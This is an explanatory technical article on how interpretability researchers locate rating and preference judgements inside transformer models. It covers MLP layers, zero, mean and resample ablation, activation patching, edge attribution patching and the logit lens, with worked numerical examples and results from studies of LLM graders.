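# Locating preference and quality judgements in transformer MLP layers by causal ablation

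## Judgements, preferences and the parts of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Companies and researchers increasingly use these models to score answers, essays and summaries. Work on locating judgement tries to find which parts of the model produce the score. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Its main method is to interfere with one part of the network and measure how the output changes.

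The location matters because developers use model graders to score benchmarks, moderate content and supply training signals for other models, and the graders are not always consistent. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict on the same pair. An engineer could repair the evaluation and the choice of answer word separately if they happen in different parts of the network, but a repair to the evaluation could damage both it and the model's stored facts if those two share parts.

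### From prompt to token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose a user pastes in a response and adds the prompt "On a scale of 1 to 5, how helpful is this response? Rating:". A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

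Each token position keeps a running vector of this kind, called the residual stream, throughout the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because every layer reads from it and adds a result back in, while the stream itself does no processing. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

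A transformer layer has two stages. In the first, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes a weight for every position up to and including the current one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the current position's residual stream. The model needs this stage to produce its score at the colon after "Rating", because the vector there starts out with information only about the colon. Only attention heads can bring in information about the response's helpfulness from earlier positions.

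The second stage is the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer). It processes each position separately. If h is the residual stream at one position after the heads have added their part, the update is

h_new = h + MLP(h), where MLP(h) = W₂ g(W₁h)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and g is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. (The formula leaves out constant terms and a rescaling step that comes before each stage.) Multiplying by W₁ stretches the vector, typically to about four times its length, and multiplying by W₂ brings it back to size. Each entry of the stretched vector, after g, is one hidden unit, or neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the same update neuron by neuron, which amounts to

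MLP(h) = g(k₁·h) v₁ + g(k₂·h) v₂ + … + g(kₘ·h) vₘ

Here k₁ is the pattern the first neuron responds to, and v₁ is the vector it writes. Training fixes both, so the input determines only the number that multiplies v₁. If v₁ is (0.5, −1, 0) and the match k₁·h is 2, the neuron adds (1, −2, 0) to the residual stream. If the match is −3, g turns it into zero and the neuron adds nothing. Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated version, which multiplies two readings of the stream to get the neuron's value. That value can be negative, so the neuron can subtract its vector as well as add it, but the vector is still fixed.

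In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues compared this arrangement to a memory. They conjectured that each k is a key that matches some pattern in the input, and that the corresponding v represents the tokens likely to come next. The comparison has lasted, and a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual division of labour as heads routing information between positions and MLP layers transforming it and often retrieving facts. This reputation for storing facts is the reason to ask whether a model grading a text uses the same MLP layers as one recalling a capital city.

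Researchers usually intervene on one attention head or one MLP layer at a time. Themis, a grader that Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined in *Beyond Scores*, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 heads but only 32 MLP layers. A head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while an MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so removing one component can be a small intervention or a very large one.

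After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split a logit into the direct contribution of each component. The split leaves out indirect effects, such as how a head in layer 5 changes what layers 6 and above receive. Measuring that effect requires changing the head's output and running the rest of the model again.

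### Expected rating and logit difference

A printed digit is a poor measuring instrument. A grader can slip from near-certainty about a 4 to a bare lead for the 4 and print the same thing both times. Researchers therefore work with the probabilities. The expected rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one:

expected rating = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

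A logit difference is the logit of one token minus the logit of another. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, because the softmax divides each token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. The invented numbers below show both measures before and after a change inside the model.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(1) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
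| P(2) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(3) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| P(4) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| P(5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected rating | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| Logit difference, 4 minus 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Logit difference, 3 minus 1 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

The expected rating before the change is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70, and the logit difference between 4 and 2 is ln(0.40/0.10), or about 1.39. The change moves 0.15 of probability from 3 to 1, and 4 is still the most likely digit. Someone who tracked only the logit difference between 4 and 2 would find no effect, even though the difference between 3 and 1 completely reverses.

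The expected rating avoids that problem because it covers all five digits. However, it can't distinguish a model that puts all its probability on 3 from one so damaged by an intervention that it spreads its probability evenly from 1 to 5, since both have an expected rating of 3.00.

A model always gives a little probability to tokens that are not ratings, so Vasava and Jiang rescale the five rating probabilities to add up to 1 before averaging. Many vocabularies also contain the same digit with and without a leading space, and careful measurement requires pooling these variants. Feldhus and colleagues use the expected rating to trace their circuits, while Vasava and Jiang use either measure, depending on the experiment.

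### Three things called preference

The literature uses "preference" for three things that are easy to confuse: judgements about a text, a model's own choices, and the effects of training a model on human preferences.

In a judgement task, the model scores, labels or ranks text it is given. Feldhus and colleagues use datasets in which the model judges, among other things, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, and how many stars a Yelp review deserves. They also use RewardBench, a collection of better and worse answers to user requests. Testing a model on RewardBench is usually called "preference evaluation", but it is still a judgement task because the model assesses text written by others.

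A model's own choice between options is a different kind of output from a grade it gives a text. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, play a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to get as many points as it can. Some prompts add that picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain" of a stated intensity, and others add that picking 2 brings pleasure. Without these additions, the model maximised its points. It avoided 3 almost completely when 3 brought pain, and it often gave up a point for pleasure. Bianco and Shiller measure the choice as the logit difference between the tokens "2" and "3", and they leave open whether the model feels anything.

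In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training, people compare answers and developers adjust the model's weights to make the favoured kind of answer more likely. The preferences belong to the people, so a researcher can locate in the network only a difference between the model before and after training.

A location found for a judgement, a choice or the effect of training need not hold for the other two, because the experiments compare different things. To locate a judgement, researchers feed one model a good text and a bad text and look for the components that carry the difference. To locate a choice, they vary the stakes attached to the options. To locate the effect of training, they feed two models the same text. Training might mostly change tone or length, for example, and have its largest effects on components that don't grade text.

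Vasava and Jiang's results show that the layers training changes most can differ from the layers that compute a judgement. They compared Themis with Llama-3-8B, the model that its developers started from. The MLP layers above layer 15, which assemble the rating, had about as much influence in Llama-3-8B as in Themis. The main differences were that, in Themis, the MLP layers below layer 15 contributed less at the final position and the rating emerged two layers earlier. A researcher who looked only for what training had changed would focus on the lower layers and could miss the ones that write the score. This is one pair of models, and Themis learned to grade summaries, which differs from general preference training. The two locations may coincide in some other models, but only an experiment can settle that.

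### Information that is readable and information that is used

Suppose a researcher suspects that layer 10 of a model already holds a verdict on the response. The cheapest test is a linear probe. The researcher runs the model on many responses with known labels, helpful or unhelpful, saves the vector h from layer 10 each time, and fits a simple classifier

prediction = f(w·h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and f a function that turns the result into a label or a probability. If the probe predicts the labels of new responses well, the information is there in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

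A probe can detect a property in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose one entry of the residual stream is +1 when the response contains the word "thanks" and −1 otherwise, but every later layer and the unembedding give that entry a weight of zero. A probe for the word would score 100 per cent, yet deleting the entry would change no rating. Real cases are messier, but Barez and colleagues also warn that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest, such as length instead of helpfulness.

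One partial safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well as the real probe, the real probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. If a probe cannot predict the real labels, the information might still be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews studies in which probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, stored facts, and the right answer when the model went on to give a wrong one. Because so much information can be read from the residual stream, a successful probe for "quality" is weak evidence that the model uses that information to grade.

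Researchers therefore intervene by removing a component's output (ablation), copying in an activation from a different run (activation patching), or pushing an activation in a chosen direction (steering). They then check whether the expected rating or the logit difference changes.

Bianco and Shiller ran both kinds of test on the same model and got different results. Their probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from layers 0 and 1 onwards. This result is weaker than it looks, because the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", a classifier that only counted words also picked up much of the signal, and they tested the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them. When they added a pain-to-pleasure direction to the activations, the choice between 2 and 3 shifted most at the attention output of layer 14, far above the layers where the probes first succeeded.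 Layer 14 may not be the true peak, because it is near the end of the range they searched, which covered only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

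## How ablation and activation patching measure a component's contribution

Intervention experiments on judgement usually start from a minimal pair of prompts. The two prompts share a template and have the same number of tokens, but one contains a text that deserves a high rating and the other a text that deserves a low one. Researchers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted, run the model on both, and then swap or remove internal activations to find which ones produce the difference between the two ratings.

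### Building minimal pairs

Feldhus and colleagues build their pairs from labelled datasets. They match grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones of equal token count from CoLA, and use the same question for both, which asks about grammatical acceptability on a scale of 1 to 5. They also match five-star Yelp reviews with one-star reviews and discard those in between. Requiring equal token counts leaves 145 CoLA pairs, and they use at most 500 pairs for any task.

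The two prompts in a pair must have the same length because the methods below subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. Different pairs can have different lengths, so Feldhus and colleagues count positions from the end of the prompt. This aligns the template's closing words across all pairs, but an earlier position may hold a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

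The two sentences in such a pair also differ in subject and vocabulary. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of these differences, but only if they are unrelated to the label. Vasava and Jiang control for these differences more closely by planting errors. They had GPT-4o insert a fixed number of errors of one type, such as swapped names or wrong tenses, into a news summary and list the tokens it had changed, so they know exactly where the errors are. They checked about 20 pairs per error type by hand, and typically 19 or 20 passed. However, planted errors may differ from the faults of a naturally weak summary.

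The choice of corrupted prompt partly determines what the experiment measures, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which compares methods for locating computations in language models. If the good answers in a set of pairs are all more formal than the bad ones, a component that responds to formality will appear to respond to quality.

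### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output and lets the rest of the network run as normal. The main variants differ in what they replace it with. Suppose an MLP layer writes along a direction that raises the rating. It writes 5 units for a good text, 3 for the paired bad text, and 4 on average over many texts.

| Ablation | Output on the good text becomes | Change | What it tests |
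|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | Whether the model needs anything the layer writes |
| Mean | 4 | −1 | Whether it needs what the layer writes about this text in particular |
| Resample | 3 | −2 | Whether it needs the difference between this text and its partner |

Zero ablation has the largest effect here, but four of the five units it removes are also present for the average text. Those four units might only make the next token likely to be a digit, without affecting which digit. A large effect from zero ablation therefore doesn't show that the layer computes a judgement. Zero ablation can also disrupt later layers because a layer that always outputs about 4 never gives them a 0 in normal use.

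Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output, but the result depends on which texts go into the average. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used it to test for gender bias in how a model resolves pronouns, because each way of building corrupted prompts would have exposed only part of the mechanism. They averaged over 16 examples that covered all four kinds of prompt.

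Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input, usually the other half of the minimal pair. The replacement is therefore a value the component really produces, and the experiment isolates the effect of whatever differs within the pair. But it misses whatever the pair keeps constant. If a layer writes 5 units for both texts, resampling changes nothing, even if the model can't produce a rating without that layer.

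Ablation results are hard to compare when the experiments used different variants of the method. Feldhus and colleagues zero whole components when they test a model's general knowledge, but insert corrupted values one connection at a time when they test the rating. These interventions differ in strength as well as in target, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable.

### Copying activations between runs

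To restore a clean activation in a corrupted run by activation patching, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations and its rating.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the rating.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved clean output. All later layers then compute with the replacement.
4. Compare the new rating with the first two.

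If inserting a component's clean activation into a corrupted run returns the rating to its clean value, that activation is sufficient to restore the rating. The reverse experiment, which is the same as resample ablation, inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the rating then falls to its corrupted value, the clean activation was necessary for the clean rating.

Restoring a component in the corrupted run and corrupting it in the clean run can give different results. Suppose two attention heads carry the same evidence of quality to the final position, and the model gives a high rating if at least one of them is intact. Restoring either head in the corrupted run then brings back the whole rating, but corrupting either head in the clean run has no effect, because the other still carries the evidence. If a high rating instead requires both heads, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting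 one removes the high rating. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss both heads in one of these cases.

An early head that is "sufficient" to restore the rating can do so only because every later layer still works, so the experiment doesn't show that the head could produce a rating by itself.

Researchers also choose how much to copy and where. To find where in the text the model detects a planted error, Vasava and Jiang restore the clean output of one layer's MLP or attention stage in a six-token window starting at the error. In a second experiment, they restore outputs only at the final position to find the depth at which the rating forms. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, copy the whole residual stream at one layer and the last position. Because that vector contains everything earlier layers have written there, the result indicates a depth in the network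 but not which component was responsible.

A patch that moves the output from 2 to 4 may have carried either the judgement that the text is good or just the digit 4. Thavarasa and Sukumar solved a similar problem with an extra prompt. They gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and a number above 5, so the correct output was "dog". They then copied in activations from a prompt with the answers swapped, where a number above 5 calls for "cat". The model should still print "dog" if the copied vector holds only the fact that the condition is true, but "cat" if it holds the answer word.

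In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, patches from the swapped prompt almost never changed the answer at layers 20 to 22 but changed it 99 per cent of the time at layer 23. A second swapped prompt, with a number of 5 or less, produced the opposite pattern. This is the expected result if the vector holds the condition's truth value up to layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23. An equivalent test for ratings could include a prompt that makes 1 the best score, so that better items get lower digits.

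### The normalised effect

A patch that moves the rating by one point has done a lot if the clean and corrupted ratings are one point apart, and much less if they are four points apart. Researchers therefore divide the movement by the gap:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean rating is 4.2, the corrupted rating 1.8 and the patched rating 3.0, the effect is (3.0 − 1.8) / (4.2 − 1.8) = 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5, so the patch has restored half the difference. An effect of 0 means the rating stayed at its corrupted value, and 1 means it returned fully to its clean value. Effects below 0 or above 1 are possible because a patch can move the rating further from the clean value or beyond it. The same formula works with logit differences in place of ratings.

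The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. Here are three invented pairs, the first of them the one above:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4.20 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Pair 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| Pair 3 | 3.02 | 2.98 | 3.08 | 2.50 |

The patch moved the third rating by only 0.1 points, but the gap was 0.04, so the effect is five times that of the first pair. The three effects have a mean of 1.20, which is not close to any of them, and a median of 0.60.

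Feldhus and colleagues skip pairs with a gap below 0.05 and report the median. Vasava and Jiang also drop pairs with small gaps, but they use a trimmed mean, which excludes the most extreme values. A third option is to divide the total movement by the total gap, which gives 2.50 / 4.44 = 0.56 in the example, but pairs with large gaps then dominate the result. When Feldhus and colleagues tried this on Gemma-3-12B, five connections appeared to restore 110 per cent of the gap on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They treated the figure as an artefact of the pooling and kept the median as their main measure.

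Dropping pairs also leaves only those where the model's rating clearly responds to the difference in quality, so the results provide little evidence about how the model handles faults it overlooks.

A patch can also damage the output in a way the ratio doesn't reflect. If the combined probability of the five digits falls from 0.95 to 0.02, rescaling those five probabilities to add up to 1 still gives an ordinary-looking expected rating. Thavarasa and Sukumar guard against the same kind of problem in their task by counting a changed answer only if the two possible answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

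### Edges, and the cost of testing them

Patching a component's output changes what every later component receives from it. To find the route that information takes, researchers patch one connection, or edge, at a time. An edge runs from the component that writes the information (the sender) to the component that reads it (the receiver).

Researchers can isolate the edge from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver) because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose the receiver reads a total of 10 along some direction in the corrupted run, and the sender contributes 2 in that run but 3 in the clean run. The researcher gives this receiver 11 and leaves the total at 10 for every other component. Any change in the rating then comes from that edge and its effects on later layers.

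Testing each edge separately is slow because there are so many. Feldhus and colleagues count about 1.46 million candidates for the CoLA rating task on Gemma-3-12B. Testing each one on all 145 pairs would take about 212 million runs of the model, or more than three weeks at an assumed 100 runs a second. The number of edges depends on prompt length and on how finely the researcher divides the network. Haklay and colleagues, who treat each attention head as having three separate inputs, report 26 to 34 million edges for Llama-3-8B, depending on the task.

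ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests edges one by one. It removes an edge, runs the model, and leaves the edge out permanently if the output measure drops by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining components and edges form a circuit, a small set that is supposed to account for the behaviour. The method takes so much compute that Feldhus and colleagues could run it on only ten pairs, for a single dataset and two models.

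### Estimating edge effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Take one receiver in the corrupted run. Let x be the vector it reads, and let F(x) be the expected rating as a function of that vector, with the rest of the run fixed except for what the receiver itself goes on to affect. Restoring the edge from a sender S adds the difference between the sender's two outputs:

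Δ = S_clean − S_corrupted

The gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast the rating changes with each entry of x. A Taylor expansion gives

F(x + Δ) = F(x) + Δ·∇F(x) + terms of second order and higher

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves an estimate of how much the patch would change the rating:

score = (S_clean − S_corrupted)·∇F(x)

Suppose the sender's output is (1.0, 0.5) in the clean run and (0.2, 0.9) in the corrupted run, and the gradient at the receiver is (0.5, 0.25). The difference between the outputs is (0.8, −0.4), so the score is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3. The method predicts that restoring this edge would raise the rating by 0.3 points.

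Using gradients reduces the computation because one backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training, produces the gradient at every receiver at once. Each pair of prompts needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass. After that, each edge requires only multiplying two lists of numbers.

The patch that the score estimates depends on which run the researcher uses to compute the gradient. Feldhus and colleagues compute it on the corrupted run, so their score estimates the effect of restoring an edge. Haklay and colleagues describe computing it on the original input, which estimates the effect of inserting the counterfactual activation.

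### Keeping token positions apart

The original method adds up an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay and colleagues show that this can distort the ranking of edges. An edge with a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0 and ranks last, although it may be the most important edge at both positions. An edge with small scores at many positions can also rank above one with a large score at a single position.

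Both effects were measured in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task where it completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Preventing scores from cancelling across positions changed 17 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, and the second effect was about as large. By comparison, rankings by the same method on different samples of the data differed by only about 4 per cent.

Their solution, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that run between positions. Only attention heads create such edges. Let A(j,i) be the weight that a head at position j gives to position i, and V(i) the value vector that it copies from there. The head's output, before a final matrix multiplication, is

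Z(j) = A(j,1)·V(1) + A(j,2)·V(2) + … + A(j,j)·V(j)

Replacing the value vector at position i with its clean version changes this sum by A(j,i) times the difference between the two vectors. The score for the connection from i to j is therefore

score = A(j,i) × (V_clean(i) − V_corrupted(i))·∇Z(j)

where ∇Z(j) is the gradient of the rating with respect to the head's output at j. If the head gives position i a weight of 0.6, and the value difference multiplied by the gradient comes to 0.5, the score is 0.3.

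The weights depend on two other vectors, a query at position j and a key at each position i. Replacing a key can shift the weights of all positions together, so there is no equally simple formula for its effect. Haklay and colleagues recompute the head's output with the new key or query and multiply the change in output by the gradient. Feldhus and colleagues score only the value vectors, so their scores for connections between tokens capture changes in what a head copies but not in which positions it attends to. Those scores can understate the role of a head that matters because it attends to a misspelt word in the bad text and to nothing in particular in the good one.

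Haklay and colleagues found that position-aware circuits matched the older method's performance with orders of magnitude fewer edges on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one. To handle prompts of varying length, they divide each example into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "first name", and add up the scores within each span. Feldhus and colleagues align their prompts from the end instead.

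### Correcting the sign

In half of the pairs in Feldhus and colleagues' data, the clean prompt has the higher rating, and in the other half the corrupted prompt does. Adding up the scores would therefore hide the edges they are looking for. For example, restoring an edge that carries quality might raise the rating by 0.5 in a pair that goes from 1.8 (corrupted) to 4.2 (clean), but lower it by 0.5 in a pair that goes from 4.2 to 1.8, so the two scores would sum to zero.

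They therefore multiply each score by m, which is +1 if the clean rating is higher and −1 if it is lower. The example edge now scores 0.5 in both pairs, and a positive score always means that the edge moves the rating towards its clean value. Averaging the signed scores over a balanced set of pairs also cancels out edges that push the rating up regardless of which text is better. An edge that raises the rating by 0.5 in both pairs scores +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero.

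### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the network's output changes linearly between the corrupted and the clean activation. This fails when the slope changes along the way, as it can for an MLP neuron that outputs zero for any negative input. Suppose the neuron's input is −1 in the corrupted run, and restoring an edge would raise it to 2. The neuron's output would rise from 0 to 2, but the estimated effect through it is zero because the slope at −1 is zero. The estimate can also be too large near the top of the rating scale, where using the gradient may give a rise from 4.8 to 5.4 even though the expected rating can't exceed 5.

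A technique called integrated gradients reduces the problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. With five evenly spaced points from −1 to 2, the neuron's slope is 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.6, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 1.8, close to the true value of 2. This method requires several gradient computations instead of one.

The method can also fail because it scores each edge as if it were the only one to change, and the effect of changing several edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of two interchangeable heads, corrupting either one has no effect, but corrupting both removes the rating. Even exact patching of single edges misses this, so the failure is separate from the error caused by curvature along an edge.

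Feldhus and colleagues use the gradient at a single point, so these weaknesses apply to their rankings. However, they use the scores only to choose edges, then actually restore the top-ranked ones and measure the rating. This second step reveals when a set of edges has inflated scores. It can't identify an important edge that the ranking missed, but if the rating recovers fully, that edge wasn't needed for the recovery.

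### Faithfulness

Researchers evaluate a whole circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces when everything outside it is ablated. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and the corrupted prompt, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network has a logit difference of 3.0, the empty one −1.0 and the circuit 2.2, faithfulness is 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8.

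Subtracting m(∅) removes from a circuit's score whatever the network achieves with no working components. If the ablation inserts activations from the corrupted prompt, the fully ablated network behaves like the corrupted run, and the formula becomes the normalised effect for many edges at once. Feldhus and colleagues apply this form to expected ratings. They start from a corrupted run, restore increasing numbers of the highest-scoring edges, and report the median recovery over all pairs. Recovery can be poor on many pairs even when the median is 1.0, so the spread matters too.

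A circuit's faithfulness score, f, depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and plot the scores as a curve. The area under the curve is larger when a method finds components that help the model give the right answer. The area between the curve and the line f = 1, which they call the circuit-model distance, is smaller when the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, including the effects of components that work against the right answer. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 therefore improves the first measure but worsens the second.

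The distance is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.7 for random circuits in these tests. On the name task, plain edge attribution patching scored 0.15 for a small Qwen model, and integrated gradients cut this to 0.02. In GPT-2 small, both versions scored 0.03, and on hard science questions with Llama-3.1-8B the plain version did slightly better. The linear estimate thus worsens the score a lot in some cases and not at all in others. None of these tasks involves giving a rating.

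Testing every edge exactly did not always produce a better circuit. It gave the best score for GPT-2 small, 0.02, but a poor 0.49 for the Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow, and note that it still tests edges one at a time.

The choice of ablation mattered too. With edge attribution patching on GPT-2 small, resampling gave a distance of 0.03, mean ablation gave 0.29, and a constant trained to do as little damage as possible gave 0.30. Part of resampling's advantage comes from the test, which also used resampling to evaluate the circuits.

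### Random controls

Feldhus and colleagues also restore randomly chosen edges to check whether any 200 edges would give a recovery of 0.9. Recovery from random edges stays near zero for every model and task, so the result depends on which edges are restored. But this is an easy test to pass, because 200 edges are about 0.014 per cent of the 1.46 million candidates for CoLA on Gemma-3-12B, and a random draw of that size will usually miss every edge that matters.

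Ablation needs a control because removing several MLP layers damages a model whatever those layers do. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a set of knowledge questions correctly. Removing four MLP layers from its rating circuit cuts this to 30 per cent, while removing four random MLP layers cuts it to 35 per cent. Only 5 of the 50 percentage points lost then exceed the damage from random removal, so the drop is weak evidence that the circuit also stores facts.

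In Gemma-3-12B, for example, Feldhus and colleagues compare removing three heads and four MLP layers of the circuit with removing three random heads and four random MLP layers from outside it. Matching the type of component is essential because an MLP layer usually contributes far more than a single head. They draw the random components uniformly and make three draws, which give only a rough idea of the spread, especially if the damage depends heavily on which layers are drawn.

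Patching experiments can also use random controls. When Thavarasa and Sukumar replaced the copied vector with one from an unrelated prompt, the answer changed in about 4 per cent of cases. In another test, they patched only along a direction trained to represent whether the rule's condition was true. This restored 67 per cent of the difference in output, while a random direction of the same length restored 3 per cent, so the effect could not have come from the size of the change alone.

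## What the MLP layers do when a model rates a text

An MLP layer can't compare a summary with the article it summarises until attention heads have combined information from the two. Vasava and Jiang worked out which steps happen in the heads and which in the MLP layers for two graders built from open models, Themis from Llama-3-8B and Prometheus from Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

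### The path of a planted error

The planted errors come in eight kinds. Four make a news summary harder to read: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a spelling mistake, and words or clauses in the wrong order. The other four make it inaccurate: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a reference that points to the wrong person or thing, and a reversed meaning. Each altered summary has one error. Vasava and Jiang drew 200 pairs of clean and altered summaries for each kind with each of three random seeds, for a total of 4,800 pairs per grader.

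Most of these pairs dropped out because the rating barely changed. Only 25 to 40 per cent of the readability pairs passed the filter, compared with 50 to 70 per cent of the accuracy pairs, so the results for spelling and grammar cover only a minority of the errors. The averages for Themis are based on 1,361 pairs.

The first MLP effects appear at the altered token, where restoring an MLP layer's clean output raises the rating in layers 0 to 5 of both graders. Restoring it in later layers or at the next five tokens has almost no effect. Vasava and Jiang take this to mean that the early MLP layers register the error, but the result fits equally well if those layers only help represent the word itself. If the article says "London" and the summary says "Paris", the word is wrong only in relation to the article. Restoring layer 0's clean output gives the model back part of the word "London", which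 would raise the rating even if no early layer had detected a mistake.

The effect of attention around the altered token varies with the kind of error. For prepositions, the effect spreads over the next two or three tokens in layers 0 to 10, which is consistent with the heads checking nearby grammar. For names and numbers, it stays at the altered token and peaks in the middle layers, which is consistent with a lookup in the article.

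At the last position, attention matters mainly in layers 13 to 15 of Themis. In later layers the MLPs matter more, with stronger effects at layers 17 to 18 and 25 to 27 and a peak at layer 31. In Prometheus, attention has an effect at layers 14 to 17, and again at 19 to 21 and 29 to 30.

The table gives the average effect of restoring one MLP layer's clean output at the last position. The summaries come from CNN and the Daily Mail or from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Vasava and Jiang used XSum to check their results.

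| | Layers 0–14 | Layers 15–31 | Layer where the rating becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.010 | 0.151 | 26 |
| Themis, XSum | 0.007 | 0.153 | 26 |
| Prometheus, XSum | −0.003 | 0.088 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.056 | 0.131 | 28 |

An effect of 0.151 means that restoring a single upper layer recovers about 15 per cent of the difference between the clean and the altered summary. Restoring layer 17 also changes what every later layer computes, so the layers' effects overlap and can't be added together. Seventeen layers at 0.151 each would add up to 2.6 times the whole difference.

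The near-zero values below layer 15 are also less informative than they look. Until attention moves information about the error to the last position, that position holds almost the same vector in both runs, so swapping the MLP outputs there can't change the rating, whatever the layer does.

### Opposite signs in the last layer

The MLP in layer 31 affects the rating directly, because only the final rescaling and the unembedding follow it. On XSum, restoring this MLP in Themis recovers 26 to 50 per cent of the difference, depending on the kind of error. In Prometheus the effect is negative, between −7 and −15 per cent.

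Suppose a grader gives the clean summary a 4 and the altered one a 2. The measure is then the logit of "4" minus the logit of "2". In Themis, the last MLP layer favours "4" over "2" more strongly in the clean run than in the altered run, which widens the gap between the two ratings. In Prometheus, it does the reverse and cancels part of the gap that earlier layers built up. Vasava and Jiang call this an opposite-direction correction. It might keep the grader from becoming overconfident, but they didn't test its purpose.

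Two graders are too few to establish which pattern is typical, but the contrast between them shows that the last MLP layer does not always write the score.

### Reading the rating layer by layer

The right-hand column of the table comes from the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that reads a prediction out of the middle of a network. It takes the residual stream after some layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

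p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the vector at the last position after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the five digits have a total probability of 0.001 after layer 20 and "4" alone has a probability of 0.7 after layer 28, the rating has become readable between those layers.

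In Themis, the values for all five rating digits stay close to zero until about layer 22 and then rise steeply. Vasava and Jiang say the decision "crystallises" at layer 26, where the rise is steepest. In Prometheus, the rise is steepest at layer 25. The depth is the same for all eight kinds of error and both sets of summaries.

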